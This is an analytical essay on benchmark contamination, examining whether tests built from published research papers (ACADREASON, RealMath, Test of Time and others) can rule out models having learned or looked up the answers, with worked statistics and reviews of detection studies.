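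These are minimum figures, and the true ones are probably much higher. The SODA papers were submitted the previous summer, close to GPT-4.1's cutoff and well before Claude Sonnet 4's. If Kimi K2's cutoff is July 2025, there is hardly any doubt in its case, because all eight papers in the table had been published by then.

The stricter test, which uses the release date, doesn't show that any of the eight papers was new to GPT-5, the best of the models without web search, either. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and all eight papers had been published by then.

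Premise 1 is therefore false for some of the questions, and for most of the others the journal date is not enough to establish it. For current models it is false for all 50 questions, because the benchmark contains no paper from after 2025 and the stated training cutoffs of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Haiku 5.5 are in April and June 2026.

A model has not necessarily learned from a paper that was public before the training cutoff, because developers filter their training data and don't use everything on the web. But premise 1 is supposed to rule out exposure without anyone inspecting the data, and it can't do that for such a paper.

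### Whether a paywall keeps a paper out

Many of these journals charge for access, and web crawlers can't normally read articles behind a paywall. This could keep a question unseen even if its source article is older than the training cutoff, but the protection has several gaps.

The paywall covers only the publisher's copy. A draft containing the same result may be publicly available on arXiv, SSRN or an author's page, and journals usually make the abstract public. *ACADREASON* asks about each paper's main contribution, which the abstract usually summarises. A model trained on the abstract but not the full paper would still have to work out the proof, but the abstract might already have given it the result to prove.

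Publishers can also license articles to AI developers, as Taylor & Francis and Wiley have done, so a paywalled article can still enter training data in full. Unless the parties name the journals and years that a deal covers, outsiders can't tell whether it includes a particular article. Wiley publishes the *Journal of Finance* and several of the philosophy and anthropology journals on *ACADREASON*'s list. Developers may have trained on those articles, and a benchmark builder can't rely on the paywall to rule that out.

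Lee and colleagues tested how well models could identify articles from leading journals. For each of 68 papers, half from economics and half from finance, they described the setting of one finding, the cause under study and the outcome it was supposed to affect, but left out the result and all bibliographic details. The models had no web search. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly named the title, the journal and at least one author for 77.9% of the papers. Claude Opus 4.6 did so for 26.5% and GPT-5.2 for 7.4%. The seven open models averaged 0.6%.

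Gemini's training data must have included many of these papers, or at least detailed descriptions of them. The test can't show whether the text came from the journal, the NBER version or someone else's summary, because all 68 papers had circulated as working papers. The source makes little difference to a benchmark builder, since the paywall did not keep the papers' contents out of the training data.

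A model can name a paper without knowing what it found. Models were not reliably better at predicting the direction of an effect when they could identify the study, so the 77.9% is not an estimate of how many answers Gemini remembered. Lee and colleagues also note that a model may retain a finding but not the paper's title, so a failure to name the paper does not show that the model never saw it.

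## Forms of contamination that a recent date does not exclude

Premise 2, that the training data contained nothing equivalent to the question and its answer, can be false even for a new paper, which may contain an old result or a new result with a largely old proof. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, classify contamination by which precautions fail to prevent it. Keeping the questions secret stops a model from training on them, but not on the published material behind them, so Angulo et al. regard a secret medical test based on published case reports as contaminated from the start. Writing new questions after the training cutoff does not help if the model has trained on thousands of similar ones.

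They add that earlier exposure counts as contamination only if it lets the model earn its score without using the ability the test is supposed to measure. Whether an exposure is unfair therefore depends partly on what the score is for.

### Four kinds of exposure

The simplest form of contamination is training on the exact text of the question and answer. Sainz, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *NLP Evaluation in trouble*, call this the worst form. It can happen by accident, but that doesn't make the resulting scores any more valid. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, found at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 logic puzzles, in the training data of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish that data. The copies were in the data for the last stage of post-training, during which the model's ZebraLogic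 score rose from 28.4% to 32.9%. The score had already risen from 18% to 28.4% in the previous stage, where the researchers found no copies, so the model was also improving for other reasons. The developers have since corrected the error.

A paraphrase or translation can reveal the answer just as well. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on reworded test questions raised a fairly small model to the level of GPT-4. *TRUCE* (2024) describes how a model that has seen a test in English may recover the answers when it takes the same test in another language. The auction question in *ACADREASON* is harder to judge, because a model that remembered the formula for τ from the 2016 draft would still have to convert it into the question's notation. That takes some reasoning, but far less than deriving the formula, so the point would mostly reward memory.

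An earlier work by someone else may contain the same result or most of its proof. Suppose a 2012 paper on company takeovers had worked out when the only bidder breaks even, and the finance authors had applied the same argument to start-ups. A model that knew the 2012 paper would have to notice that the argument carries over, adapt it and finish the calculation. This is between recall and discovery, and some published economics papers do only this much. If the 2012 paper had also included the formula, the model would only have to recognize that it applies. A benchmark builder who searches only for earlier versions of the source paper could miss both cases.

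The last kind is practice on many questions of the same type. Nwadike and colleagues compare a model that has seen three school-level mathematics questions with one that has seen 10,000. The first model may still need to reason to answer a fourth question, but the second can answer the 10,001st by completing a familiar pattern, which they liken to muscle memory. The model has not seen the answer, so this is legitimate learning if the score is meant to show skill at that type of question, but the score is misleading as a measure of how the model would cope with an unfamiliar problem. To find out how much the pattern matters, Angulo and colleagues recommend changing names and numbers or adding irrelevant clauses, and reporting the scores on both the original and changed versions. The tester must choose the changes before scoring and keep the required reasoning the same.

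### Searching for matching text

Developers usually look for test questions in their training data by searching for shared wording. A program cuts each question into overlapping strings of a fixed length, looks for each string in the training data, and removes the passages that match. OpenAI searched for runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and for strings of 50 characters for GPT-4. Searches for long strings miss copies with small changes, and searches for short ones also match ordinary phrases.

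No minimum length of matching text will catch a restatement in different words. A benchmark might ask the solver to "prove that investors take part only if their signal is above a unique threshold", while a thesis might contain the sentence "we show that exactly one cut-off exists, and bidders with weaker evidence stay away". The two passages have no two consecutive words in common.

A search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence, as a recent business benchmark illustrates. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) built BusinessCaseBench from 615 questions taken from 238 business-school cases, which publishers sell under licence together with solutions for instructors. The researchers drew three random strings of five to ten tokens (words or parts of words) from each case and its solution, searched for them in five large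 open collections of training text (C4, The Pile, RedPajama, Dolma and DCLM), and found no matches.

This makes it unlikely that the five collections contain many of the cases in full. But Patel and colleagues acknowledge that the main models in the study, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, were trained on private data that may include material outside these collections. The absence of any matches is a little surprising, because some of the more than 700 strings searched were only a few words long, and a few of those short strings should turn up by chance in collections this large. The strings may have been unusually distinctive, or errors in converting the PDFs to text may have prevented matches. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) acknowledges that its own search had a similar limit, since it could detect contamination but not rule it out.

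Judging by the scores, the models may also have had a kind of exposure that the search could not detect. In finance, they averaged 85.9% on questions about real companies and 70.9% on questions about invented ones. Patel and colleagues suspect that the models had learned about the real companies from financial reports and the press. The questions about invented companies may have been harder, but in six of the nine disciplines that allowed a comparison, models did at least as well on invented companies as on real ones.

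### Searching for the same meaning

Spiesberger and colleagues searched for training texts that matched test questions in content but not in wording. They call this kind of overlap soft contamination. They count a training text as a duplicate if learning to solve its problem is enough to solve the test question, so a more general problem qualifies as well as a paraphrase. One test question is to write a program that flattens a list of lists into a single list. The training data contained a program that does this by a different method and shares hardly any code with the official solution.

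The researchers searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pre-training data, about 260 gigabytes of text. They first used a language model to convert every passage and test question into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar content. For two programming benchmarks, they then took up to 100 close matches per question from each of five datasets and used a second model, Gemini 3 Flash, to judge whether each was a true duplicate. They used a stronger model to recheck the matches it accepted as duplicates.

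The search found duplicates for all the questions in MBPP, a set of beginners' Python exercises, and for 75.9% of the questions in CodeForces, a set of competition problems. Easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have duplicates. The methods that developers use to clean training data would have removed few of these duplicates. The best single method caught 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates. All the methods together caught 10.9% of the duplicates for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP.

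The researchers call their figures lower bounds because they searched only part of the data and the judge missed some duplicates that a human check found. But the CodeForces figure could also be too high. The judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the non-duplicates in the human check, and each problem has hundreds of candidates. If the second check misses even one such mistake, the problem is counted as duplicated. This hardly affects MBPP, where about 40% of the close matches were real duplicates.

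To measure the effect on scores, the researchers trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the questions in a benchmark, then tested it on both halves. They used MBPP, ZebraLogic and MuSR, a set of murder mysteries in which the solver must choose between two suspects. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with a range where the researchers tried several ways of rewriting the questions.

| Benchmark | Before | Exact copies: trained half | Exact copies: other half | Same meaning: trained half | Same meaning: other half |
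|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 85.7–87.5 | 86.0–87.9 |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 28.0–39.2 | 28.4–36.8 |
| MBPP | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.1 | 53.6 |

On MuSR, the model improved by about 20 points even on mysteries whose duplicates it had never seen. It can't have remembered those answers, so it must have learned something about how such mysteries work. Training on non-duplicate texts with similar embeddings made little difference. Results on the other two benchmarks are mixed. Rewritten ZebraLogic puzzles didn't help, and one way of rewriting them lowered the score by more than eight points.

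Spiesberger and colleagues call an improvement shallow if it extends to the rest of the benchmark but not to related tests. The evidence that the improvements are shallow is weaker than their title suggests. After the MuSR training, the model did no better on a second set of detective stories, but it scored 28% there, and guessing would give about 24%, so that test may have been too hard to show any progress. After training on rewritten MBPP exercises, the model improved from 55.3% to 67.0% on HumanEval, a separate programming test, which looks like a real gain in skill. Claude Opus 4.5 also wrote the worked solutions used for training, and a better teacher model led to larger gains on MuSR, so some of the improvement may have come from imitating a stronger model's method.

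In another experiment, the researchers tried to match the amount of duplication in real training data. In the MBPP search, about 40% of the closest 0.1% of texts were duplicates, or roughly 4 in every 10,000 training examples for each question. They trained three models on 10,000 ordinary examples, and fresh copies on the same set with 500 examples replaced by rewritten mysteries, four for each of 125 MuSR questions. After ten passes through the data, the models trained on the rewritten mysteries scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other 125 questions than those trained only on ordinary examples. For Olmo 3, part of that gap came from the model without duplicates getting worse during training.

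The rate of 4 in 10,000 is realistic only for very common problems. Beginners' exercises such as flattening a list appear in many tutorials, whereas the researchers found no natural duplicates of MuSR.

### Results restated elsewhere

A theorem from a recent paper appears in far fewer equivalent versions than a Python exercise, but a single version can contain the whole answer. Besides posting a preprint, its authors may have presented it in seminar slides or a doctoral thesis. Other researchers then restate the result in lecture notes, surveys and the introductions to their own papers. If a model is trained after these restatements appear, removing the source paper from its training data would still leave them in, and a search for matching text would rarely find them.

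The experiments can't show how much a few restatements would raise a score on research questions. None of the three benchmarks contains such questions, and in the experiment with realistic amounts, the models were trained on four versions of each mystery up to ten times. But the improvement on untouched questions matters for any benchmark that makes all its questions the same way. If a developer trained a model on thousands of questions made from older papers by hiding the formula in a theorem, the model might do better on new questions of this kind without having seen the new theorems. Monthly editions with new papers, such as MathArena's, would not prevent this.

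### Detecting exposure from the model's behaviour

Outsiders can't search the training data of most leading models, so they look for signs of exposure in the models themselves. Many methods measure how well a model predicts each next word of a text, on the assumption that it will do better if it has seen the text before. But a model also predicts clichés and standard definitions well in texts it hasn't seen.

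*Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (2025) reviews 50 papers on detection and identifies eight types of assumption behind the methods. Its authors tested three of these assumptions on pre-training data and found that the methods could do about as badly as random guessing. They suggest that models may learn the general patterns of their training data rather than memorise individual texts.

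Some of the better published results on detecting whether a model was trained on a text come from unfair comparisons. If all the texts the model has seen are older than the ones it hasn't, a program can tell the two groups apart by their contents without consulting the model. *Excess Separability* (2026) reports that methods based on prediction perform near chance when this difference is absent. A method that examines the model's internal activity scored 54.0 for texts that appeared once in training and 51.9 for texts that appeared twice, where guessing scores 50. Detection is easier after heavy exposure, as when ERNIE wrote out most of GSM8K. A research result restated in one thesis and two sets of slides is much closer to the cases where these methods fail.

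The broadest recent review, by Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), covers 55 studies. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, summarise it as concluding that no detection method is consistently reliable across types of contamination, stages of training and levels of access to the model. Landgrebe and Smith argue that artificial general intelligence is impossible, so they have an interest in discounting high scores, but they infer only that testers can rarely rule out contamination, not that every high score is contaminated. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, also finds that no single method covers every type of contamination.

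However, undetected contamination may not raise scores by much. *Identifying Data Contamination in LLMs* (2025), a thesis from TU Wien, tested detection methods on mathematics problems and found none that reliably separated contaminated problems from clean ones, even in combination. It also found that contamination led to only modest gains at certain levels of difficulty and was unlikely to be the main cause of models' recent progress in mathematics.

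Developers and benchmark builders could reduce the uncertainty by reporting what they know, but few do. Angulo and colleagues examined 38 system cards, benchmark papers and evaluation reports. None fully reported whether the models might have trained on the material behind the questions, and only 11% mentioned the issue. The researchers propose a standard form on which "unknown" is an acceptable answer, which will often be the only honest answer when a question comes from a paper and the model's training data is secret.

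### When earlier learning is expertise

Human experts also learn from earlier work, and nobody would call it cheating that an economist who solves the auction problem has studied Bayes' rule, the winner's curse and many other auctions. Spiesberger and colleagues consider a similar objection to their own research, that AI developers may not need models that cope with unfamiliar tasks if they can cover all common tasks in training. The researchers accept the point, but reply that developers should then state openly that the test resembles the training data, and that even very good performance on familiar tasks may not carry over to new ones.

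The objection is convincing for general methods and for routine work. If a company wants to know whether a model can analyse standard auctions, it doesn't matter that the model was trained on thousands of them. HumanEval scores also rose after the MBPP training, which shows that training on duplicates can build a skill that is useful elsewhere. Evaluators can check for this by reporting a second test from the same field, as Spiesberger and colleagues recommend, provided that the model scores well above chance on it.

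The objection fails when the model has seen the result itself. An economist who had read the 2016 draft could write down the formula for τ without being able to derive it. The objection also fails when people use the score to predict how a model will handle problems that have no standard method, because a score earned on a familiar type of problem is a poor guide to that.

Premise 2 is therefore stricter than necessary if "equivalent" includes every related method. It need only require that the training data contained neither the result nor the decisive step of its proof. For the auction question, the public drafts contain both. The weaker premise may well be true for a paper with no public earlier version. To check, a test builder would have to search the earlier literature for the idea as well as the wording, and could still miss a thesis or a set of slides.

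## Comparing scores before and after the training cutoff

Publication dates allow a simple check for contamination that needs no access to the training data. Researchers compare a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff. If the later scores are lower, a pattern called post-cutoff decay, they suspect that the model remembered some of the earlier material. Two teams have looked for decay on questions derived from research papers and found none, which could mean that the models remembered nothing useful or that the comparison failed to detect what they remembered.

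### What the comparison assumes

Suppose a model can work out the answers to 36% of a benchmark's questions. It also remembers something useful about a fifth of the papers from before its cutoff, and this raises its chance of answering those questions from 36% to 56%. On the earlier questions it scores 0.8 × 36 + 0.2 × 56 = 40%, and on the later ones 36%. More generally,

later score − earlier score = *d* − *r* × *b*

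where *r* is the share of earlier papers that the model remembers and *b* is the number of points it gains by remembering. The remaining term, *d*, is the number of points by which the later questions are easier for a model that remembers nothing. In the example *d* is zero, *r* is 0.2 and *b* is 20, so the score falls by four points.

The test measures only the total drop in score, which combines the effect of memory with any difference in difficulty. If memory added four points to the earlier score but the later questions were four points easier, there would be no drop. Harder later questions would lower the score even if the model had memorized nothing. *ConStat* (2024), which presents a statistical test for contamination, warns that even a slightly harder comparison set can make an uncontaminated model look contaminated.

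Researchers could avoid this by keeping the questions fixed and comparing older models with newer ones. Xiao and Cheng (2026) tried this in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* and found that newer models are both more exposed and more capable, so the two effects are hard to separate. Nine of the 11 benchmarks in one set were older than all 12 models, which left no clean model for comparison on those nine. With 69 models, the estimated effect of exposure on GSM8K was positive or negative depending on how they weighted the questions.

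Questions from before and after the cutoff can easily differ in ways other than date. *LongSocialBench* (2026), a test of how well models follow online discussions, compared 18 models on threads from 2008 to 2018 and from early 2026. The models did not consistently score higher on the old threads. But the old threads came from Stack Exchange and the new ones from Hacker News, which has different kinds of discussion, and the benchmark's developers concede that the comparison can't rule out contamination.

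*DSEffi-Bench* (2026), which tests data-science programming, split its tasks at June 2024 and found pass rates 3.5% lower on average for the later ones. GPT-5.4 fell from 67.6% to 60.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 59.3% to 63.5%. With only 96 later tasks, a single model's result has a margin of error of about ten points. June 2024 is also a poor cutoff for models released in 2026, because their training data probably include much later material.

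### RealMath's higher scores on newer papers

The RealMath team automated most of the question writing. Its program extracted 14,747 theorems from 4,000 mathematics papers posted between May and September 2022. A language model, o3-mini, classified 407 of these as having a single exact answer. Another step turned those into 401 questions, and a final filter cut them to 280 by removing questions with obvious or easily guessed answers. People reviewed the full set, including a later batch, and discarded about 6%.

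The later batch came from papers posted between December 2024 and March 2025. The team tested both batches on GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 405B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose training cutoffs all fall between the two batches. The models did better on the newer papers.

RealMath considers it unlikely that mathematical research became easier in under three years. It suggests instead that the models trained on a lot of mathematics from shortly before their cutoffs, and so were more familiar with the topics of 2025 than with those of 2022. Another experiment in the paper gives this idea little support, since training GPT-4o-mini on 500 of the questions did not significantly improve its answers to the other 133. However, 500 questions may be too few to teach a model what a field is working on.

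The filter may also have hidden some decay. The 2022 papers were public long before o3-mini's own cutoff, which *Test of Time* gives as October 2023. If o3-mini had learned a 2022 result in training, it may have rated the question too easy and removed it. This couldn't have happened with results from 2025. The earlier batch would then have lost some of the questions that the tested models were most likely to have memorised.

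RealMath also gives models the paper's text up to the theorem, which makes memory less useful because the definitions and earlier results are already there. When the team withheld this text from o4-mini, its score on 111 computer science questions fell from 42.3% to 21.6%, but it still answered 24 correctly. Models solved some questions with undefined symbols, and the team concluded that the models could infer what the symbols meant. But all the computer science papers date from before November 2023, and *Test of Time* puts o4-mini's cutoff at June 2024, so o4-mini may have remembered some of them.

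### Test of Time and its derived questions

*Test of Time*, which appeared in July 2026 at ACL, a leading conference on language processing, extended the comparison to more models, a longer period and a second subject. The team collected 20,277 arXiv papers in mathematics and physics from May 2023 to June 2025. It used o4-mini to write questions from their theorems and GPT-4.1 to remove trivial or duplicate ones. Each question needed one definite answer and at least five steps to solve. The team rejected 47 of 1,690 questions by hand, which left 1,643 from 1,098 papers, spread fairly evenly over the 26 months.

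Eight models answered them without web search. The table gives the later score minus the earlier one, in percentage points.

| Model | Training cutoff | Mathematics | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | October 2023 | +2.2 | +1.6 |
| o3-mini | October 2023 | −3.5 | +4.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | −5.2 | +0.4 |
| o4-mini | June 2024 | +1.6 | +3.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | July 2024 | +2.8 | +4.4 |
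| Gemini 2.0 Flash | August 2024 | +1.5 | +5.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | August 2024 | +4.1 | +2.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | +3.1 | +5.9 |

On average, scores rose by 2.19 points after the cutoff, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.61 to 3.78. Most of the rise comes from physics, where the mean rise is 3.6 points. In mathematics it is 0.8 points, with a 95% interval from about −2.0 to 3.6, so scores there may not have changed.

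The published interval is also too narrow. *Test of Time* treats the 16 differences in the table as independent, but all eight models answered the same questions. If the physics papers of 2025 happened to yield easier questions than those of 2023, every model would score higher on the 2025 questions, and adding more models would not correct the error. *Test of Time* acknowledges that the source papers may have become easier and that its sample is small.

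For individual models, the uncertainty is larger still. Only six of the 26 months come before the end of o3-mini's cutoff month, so its earlier mathematics score is based on roughly 200 questions. That score later fell by 3.5 points, with a margin of error of about eight points either way. The cutoffs are also somewhat uncertain, since the team took them from a list a volunteer had compiled on GitHub, a code-sharing site.

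The team also compared shorter periods of two to five months on each side of the cutoff and again found no consistent fall in scores. Changes in difficulty are less of a concern over these periods, because mathematics does not change much in a few months. But the pre-cutoff papers in this comparison came out just before the cutoff, so other researchers had the least time to cite, summarise and restate them. A model is therefore less likely to have learned their results than those of papers from two years earlier.

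### Cloze questions from the same papers

The *Test of Time* team suspected that the models had seen many of the papers, but that turning theorems into questions had made the material hard to recognise. To check this, the team wrote questions closer to the original text. For each paper, o4-mini blanked out five meaningful words or phrases in the abstract, and the models had to fill them in. In one question, from a paper on "The Symplectic Schur Process", they had to supply the missing word before "Schur process".

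Another copy of o4-mini graded the replies. It agreed with human graders on 94% of a sample of 500. The team ran this test on the RealMath papers with the three models from RealMath's comparison, and on 400 of its own papers with three newer models.

| Papers | Model | Before cutoff (%) | After cutoff (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealMath | GPT-4o-mini | 33.9 | 30.0 | −3.8 |
| RealMath | Llama 3.1 405B | 48.1 | 42.9 | −5.3 |
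| RealMath | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45.1 | 41.5 | −3.5 |
| *Test of Time* | o4-mini | 49.7 | 49.0 | −0.7 |
| *Test of Time* | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40.0 | 37.7 | −2.3 |
| *Test of Time* | Llama 4 Scout | 34.2 | 32.7 | −1.5 |

The same three models did better on newer RealMath papers when they had to derive a formula, but worse when they had to complete an abstract. Scores on two measures of word overlap, which need no LLM judge, also fell for all three.

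The drops in score on the team's own papers are much less convincing. With five blanks in each of 400 abstracts, the test has 2,000 questions and a margin of error of more than four points, so none of the three drops is clearly different from zero. Llama 4 Scout's score rose slightly on one of the overlap measures.

Even the larger drops in score need not come from memorized abstracts. Mathematicians keep introducing new terms, and a model trained in 2023 will be worse at predicting a term that became common in 2024, whether or not it was trained on any of the test abstracts. The RealMath batches are more than two years apart, long enough for vocabulary to change. The papers in the team's own set are closer together in date, and the drops are smaller, as one would expect if changing vocabulary explained part of them.

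A similar pattern appears in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), which had GPT-4.1 propose research questions in astronomy as if from various dates in the past. The researchers checked whether later papers had answered them. The share of answered questions was 14.7% when the later papers fell within the model's training period and 16.0% when they did not, a difference that chance could easily explain. But the wording of the proposals was slightly closer to that of the later papers when the model could have read them. The researchers caution that differences between the periods could also explain the closer wording.

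### Rewriting programming problems

*Test of Time* next tried to remove the decay that other researchers had found on LiveCodeBench, a collection of dated programming problems, where models did worse on problems released after their training cutoffs. It took 400 of these problems, released between May 2023 and March 2024, and used o4-mini to change the names, setting and test values while keeping the method of solution. For example, a problem about finding two numbers in a list with a given sum became one about finding two weights with a given total.

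After this light rewriting, the decay disappeared or shrank. Questions based on Wikipedia gave a similar result. In one case, though, GPT-4o-mini still scored 4.99 points lower on the later questions after the rewriting.

Rewriting a question can change its difficulty as well as hide its source. Xiao and Cheng found that paraphrasing HellaSwag, a test in which models choose the most plausible ending to a passage, lowered even clean models' scores by about 21 points. If rewriting made all the LiveCodeBench problems equally harder, the gap between old and new problems would stay roughly the same, so that can't easily explain the result. Rewriting would have to increase the difficulty of the older problems more than the newer ones, for some reason other than models no longer recognizing them. With only a few hundred problems, that could happen by chance.

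### Tracing answers to training documents

The most direct way to find out whether a document affected a model's answer would be to retrain the model without it. Doing this for every document would take far too much computation, so researchers estimate the effect with influence functions. These compare two lists of numbers, each with one entry per weight in the model. The first list, *a*, gives how much a small increase in each weight would raise the log probability of a given answer. The second, *t*, gives how training on the document changes each weight. If the two lists point in the same direction, the document made the answer more likely.

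In a toy model with only two weights, suppose *a* is (2, 1). A document that pushes the weights by (1, 0) gets a score of 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2. Another that pushes them by (−1, 1) gets 2 × (−1) + 1 × 1 = −1, so it made the answer less likely. In a real model, some combinations of weights affect predictions much more than others, and the full formula corrects for this:

influence = *a*ᵀ (*G* + *kI*)⁻¹ *t*

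The matrix *G* describes how sensitive the model is to changes in each direction. Its inverse keeps a few very sensitive directions from dominating the result, and the term *kI*, a small constant times the identity matrix, keeps the calculation stable. For a model with seven billion weights, *G* is too large to compute exactly, so *Test of Time* approximates it using 10,000 documents from the training data.

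The team used a version of OLMo 2 and 40 papers it had found in the model's training data. For each paper, the team calculated which of the sampled documents most influenced the model's answer to a cloze question and its answer to a derived question. The source paper ranked first for 31 of the 40 cloze questions (77.5%) and 7 of the 40 derived questions (17.5%).

This supports the idea that derived questions depend less on the source text, but it does not show that they are free of its influence. The source came first among 10,000 documents in seven of 40 cases, far more often than chance would produce. The cloze result is also partly due to the method. A cloze question consists mostly of the abstract, so training on the paper and training on the missing word will push the weights in similar directions, even if the model could have guessed the word from general knowledge.

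The 10,000 documents are a tiny part of the training data, so a lecture note outside the sample may have influenced an answer more than the top-ranked paper. The result also comes from a fairly small model, and *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) reports that earlier research found that larger models memorise more.

### Two readings of the missing decay

On the first reading, models can't use what they remember of a paper to solve a multi-step problem derived from it. A test builder could then derive questions from 2015 papers almost as safely as from last month's. In *Beyond Memorization*, an earlier version of *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) took roughly this view, presenting questions that need several steps of reasoning as a defence against contamination.

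The second interpretation is that the models do benefit from having seen the papers, but the comparison fails to detect it. The benefit may be too small to detect with this number of questions, or easier questions after the cutoff may cancel it out. In the final version of the paper, the team used the same 1,643 questions as in the first but concluded mainly that post-cutoff decay depends heavily on how the questions are written. They no longer claim that a lack of decay means a lack of contamination.

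Experiments that deliberately expose models to test material give the second reading considerable support. In *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained ten models on benchmark questions and then tested them on versions rewritten in 20 ways, including paraphrase, translation and added context. They measured how often a model's result on a rewritten question, right or wrong, stayed the same after the training. None of the 20 methods was significantly better across all five benchmarks than leaving the questions unchanged. Spiesberger and colleagues also found that soft contamination can raise scores.

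Singh measured the effect of exposure more directly. Each task asked a model to choose which of four values to insert into a database query or a short program. The right choice depended only on a made-up fact that appeared nowhere else. Singh trained one copy of each model on half of these facts and a second copy on the other half, then tested both on all the tasks. Copies that had not seen the relevant fact scored about 25%, the same as guessing. Copies that had seen it scored between 3.2 and 10.7 points higher, depending on the model and type of task. The advantage was almost the same for paraphrased tasks, and remained between 2.8 and 5.6 points when Singh also changed the structure of the database or program.

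A check based on wording can miss a model's exposure to test questions. The models that Xiao and Cheng examined included eight that other researchers had deliberately trained on paraphrased test questions. Comparing scores on the original and paraphrased versions flagged none of the eight. The contamination showed up only in a comparison with newly written questions, on which the models scored about 33 points lower than on the paraphrases.

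These experiments don't fully refute the first reading, because Singh repeated each training record 32 times, far more exposure than a typical research paper would get. A model may see a specialised paper only once or twice, and *Position* (2026), a paper on how models learn during training, notes that apparent memorisation after a single exposure is often a reconstruction from common patterns. The tasks also differ, because the remembered fact was the answer in every version of Singh's test, whereas a derived question may require the model to adapt a remembered theorem.

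Exposure to test material also doesn't always raise scores. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on Llama 3, found a large apparent overlap between the training data and two benchmarks, MATH and the reading test SQuAD, but no gain in scores. Meta's researchers acknowledged that their search might have counted too many chance matches as overlap.

A narrower version of the first reading is well supported, namely that rewriting makes it harder for a model to use its memory of a text's exact wording. It is much less certain that rewriting also stops a model from using a result it remembers, which is what matters for a question like the one about the auction, whose answer is in public drafts.

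The first reading is even harder to justify for the rest of *ACADREASON*. Neither RealMath nor *Test of Time* includes law, philosophy or economics, and both ask for exact answers to technical questions. In *ACADREASON*, a model that remembered a proposal from the source, such as the nationality verification centres in the law example, could state it regardless of how the annotators had worded the question.

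### What would separate the readings

An experiment like Singh's could settle much of this. Researchers would train two copies of an open model, each on a different half of a set of new papers, and test both on cloze and derived questions about all the papers. Each question would be answered by one copy trained on the relevant paper and one that wasn't, so differences in difficulty would cancel out. The first reading would be right if exposure helped only with cloze questions, and the second if it also helped with derived questions. Varying the exposure from a single appearance of each paper to dozens of copies and restatements would show how much a model needs before its scores improve.

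Another test requires no training and compares pairs of models from the same developer with different cutoffs. *Test of Time* includes four such pairs. Papers from between the two cutoffs could be in the newer model's training data but not in the older one's. If memory affects scores, the newer model's lead should be larger on those papers than on papers that both models could have seen or that neither could. The test also gives both models the same questions, but the newer model might have improved more in some fields than in others.

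A third possibility is to repeat RealMath's test of o4-mini without the surrounding text, using papers from after the cutoff. If the model could still answer about a fifth of the questions, it would be inferring the missing definitions, as the team believes. A much lower score would suggest that it had answered the original questions from memory.

### How many questions the comparison needs

The number of questions limits how small a change a comparison before and after the cutoff can detect. Suppose a model scores about 40% and a researcher wants to detect a fall of four points. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real fall, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed. To meet this standard, as Xiao and Cheng explain for their own test, the difference must be at least 2.8 times its standard error, which is the typical size of the chance variation in the difference.

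For a single question with a 40% chance of a correct answer, the variance is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. With *n* questions on each side of the cutoff, the standard error of the difference is the square root of 2 × 0.24/*n*. Setting 2.8 times this equal to 0.04 and solving for *n* gives

*n* = 2.8² × 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 / 0.04² ≈ 2,350

The researcher therefore needs about 2,350 questions from before the cutoff and the same number from after it. At RealMath's rate of about 70 usable questions a month, that would take almost three years of papers on each side, and research topics could change a good deal in that time.

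*Test of Time* has 1,643 questions, enough to detect a fall of about seven points with the same reliability for o4-mini, whose cutoff is near the middle of the period. If the model remembered a fifth of the earlier papers, as in the example above, memory would have to raise its score on those papers by about 34 points to produce such a fall. Smaller benefits could easily go unnoticed, so the absence of decay is weak evidence that the models gained nothing from the papers they had seen. Consistent scores between successive editions of a benchmark, such as MathArena's, are similarly weak evidence.

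The experiment with two copies of a model would need far fewer questions, because it compares the copies on the same questions. If exactly one copy was right on 15% of the questions, about 730 questions would be enough to detect a four-point effect.

*ACADREASON* has 50 questions. Even with 25 on each side of a model's training cutoff, the comparison could reliably detect only a fall of about 39 points, from 40% to almost zero. The comparison can't be made for current models, because all 50 papers are older than their cutoffs.

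## Testing models that can search the web

A model that can search the web can look up a paper during the test, even if it never saw the paper in training. Premise 3 is meant to rule this out. When the premise fails, search-time contamination occurs, meaning that the model finds a test question, its source or its answer online while answering the question.

Questions from published papers are unusually easy for an agent to answer by copying. An agent is a language model that can use tools, such as web search, over several steps. To copy the answer to an exam question, it must find a page where someone has posted that answer. The answer to a question from a paper is in the article itself, which was online before anyone wrote the question and which its authors want people to find.

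The question may also contain words that lead to its source. The mathematics example in *ACADREASON* asks about sorting with "a pop stack equipped with a bypass operation" and comes from *Sorting permutations using a pop stack with a bypass*. The law example, about a "Schrödinger's citizen", comes from *The Dilemmas of Schrödinger's Citizenship*. Searching for either phrase would probably bring up the source.

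### What search added to the ACADREASON scores

The OPPO team tested eight agents with their usual tools. Three of them run on models that the team also tested without search.

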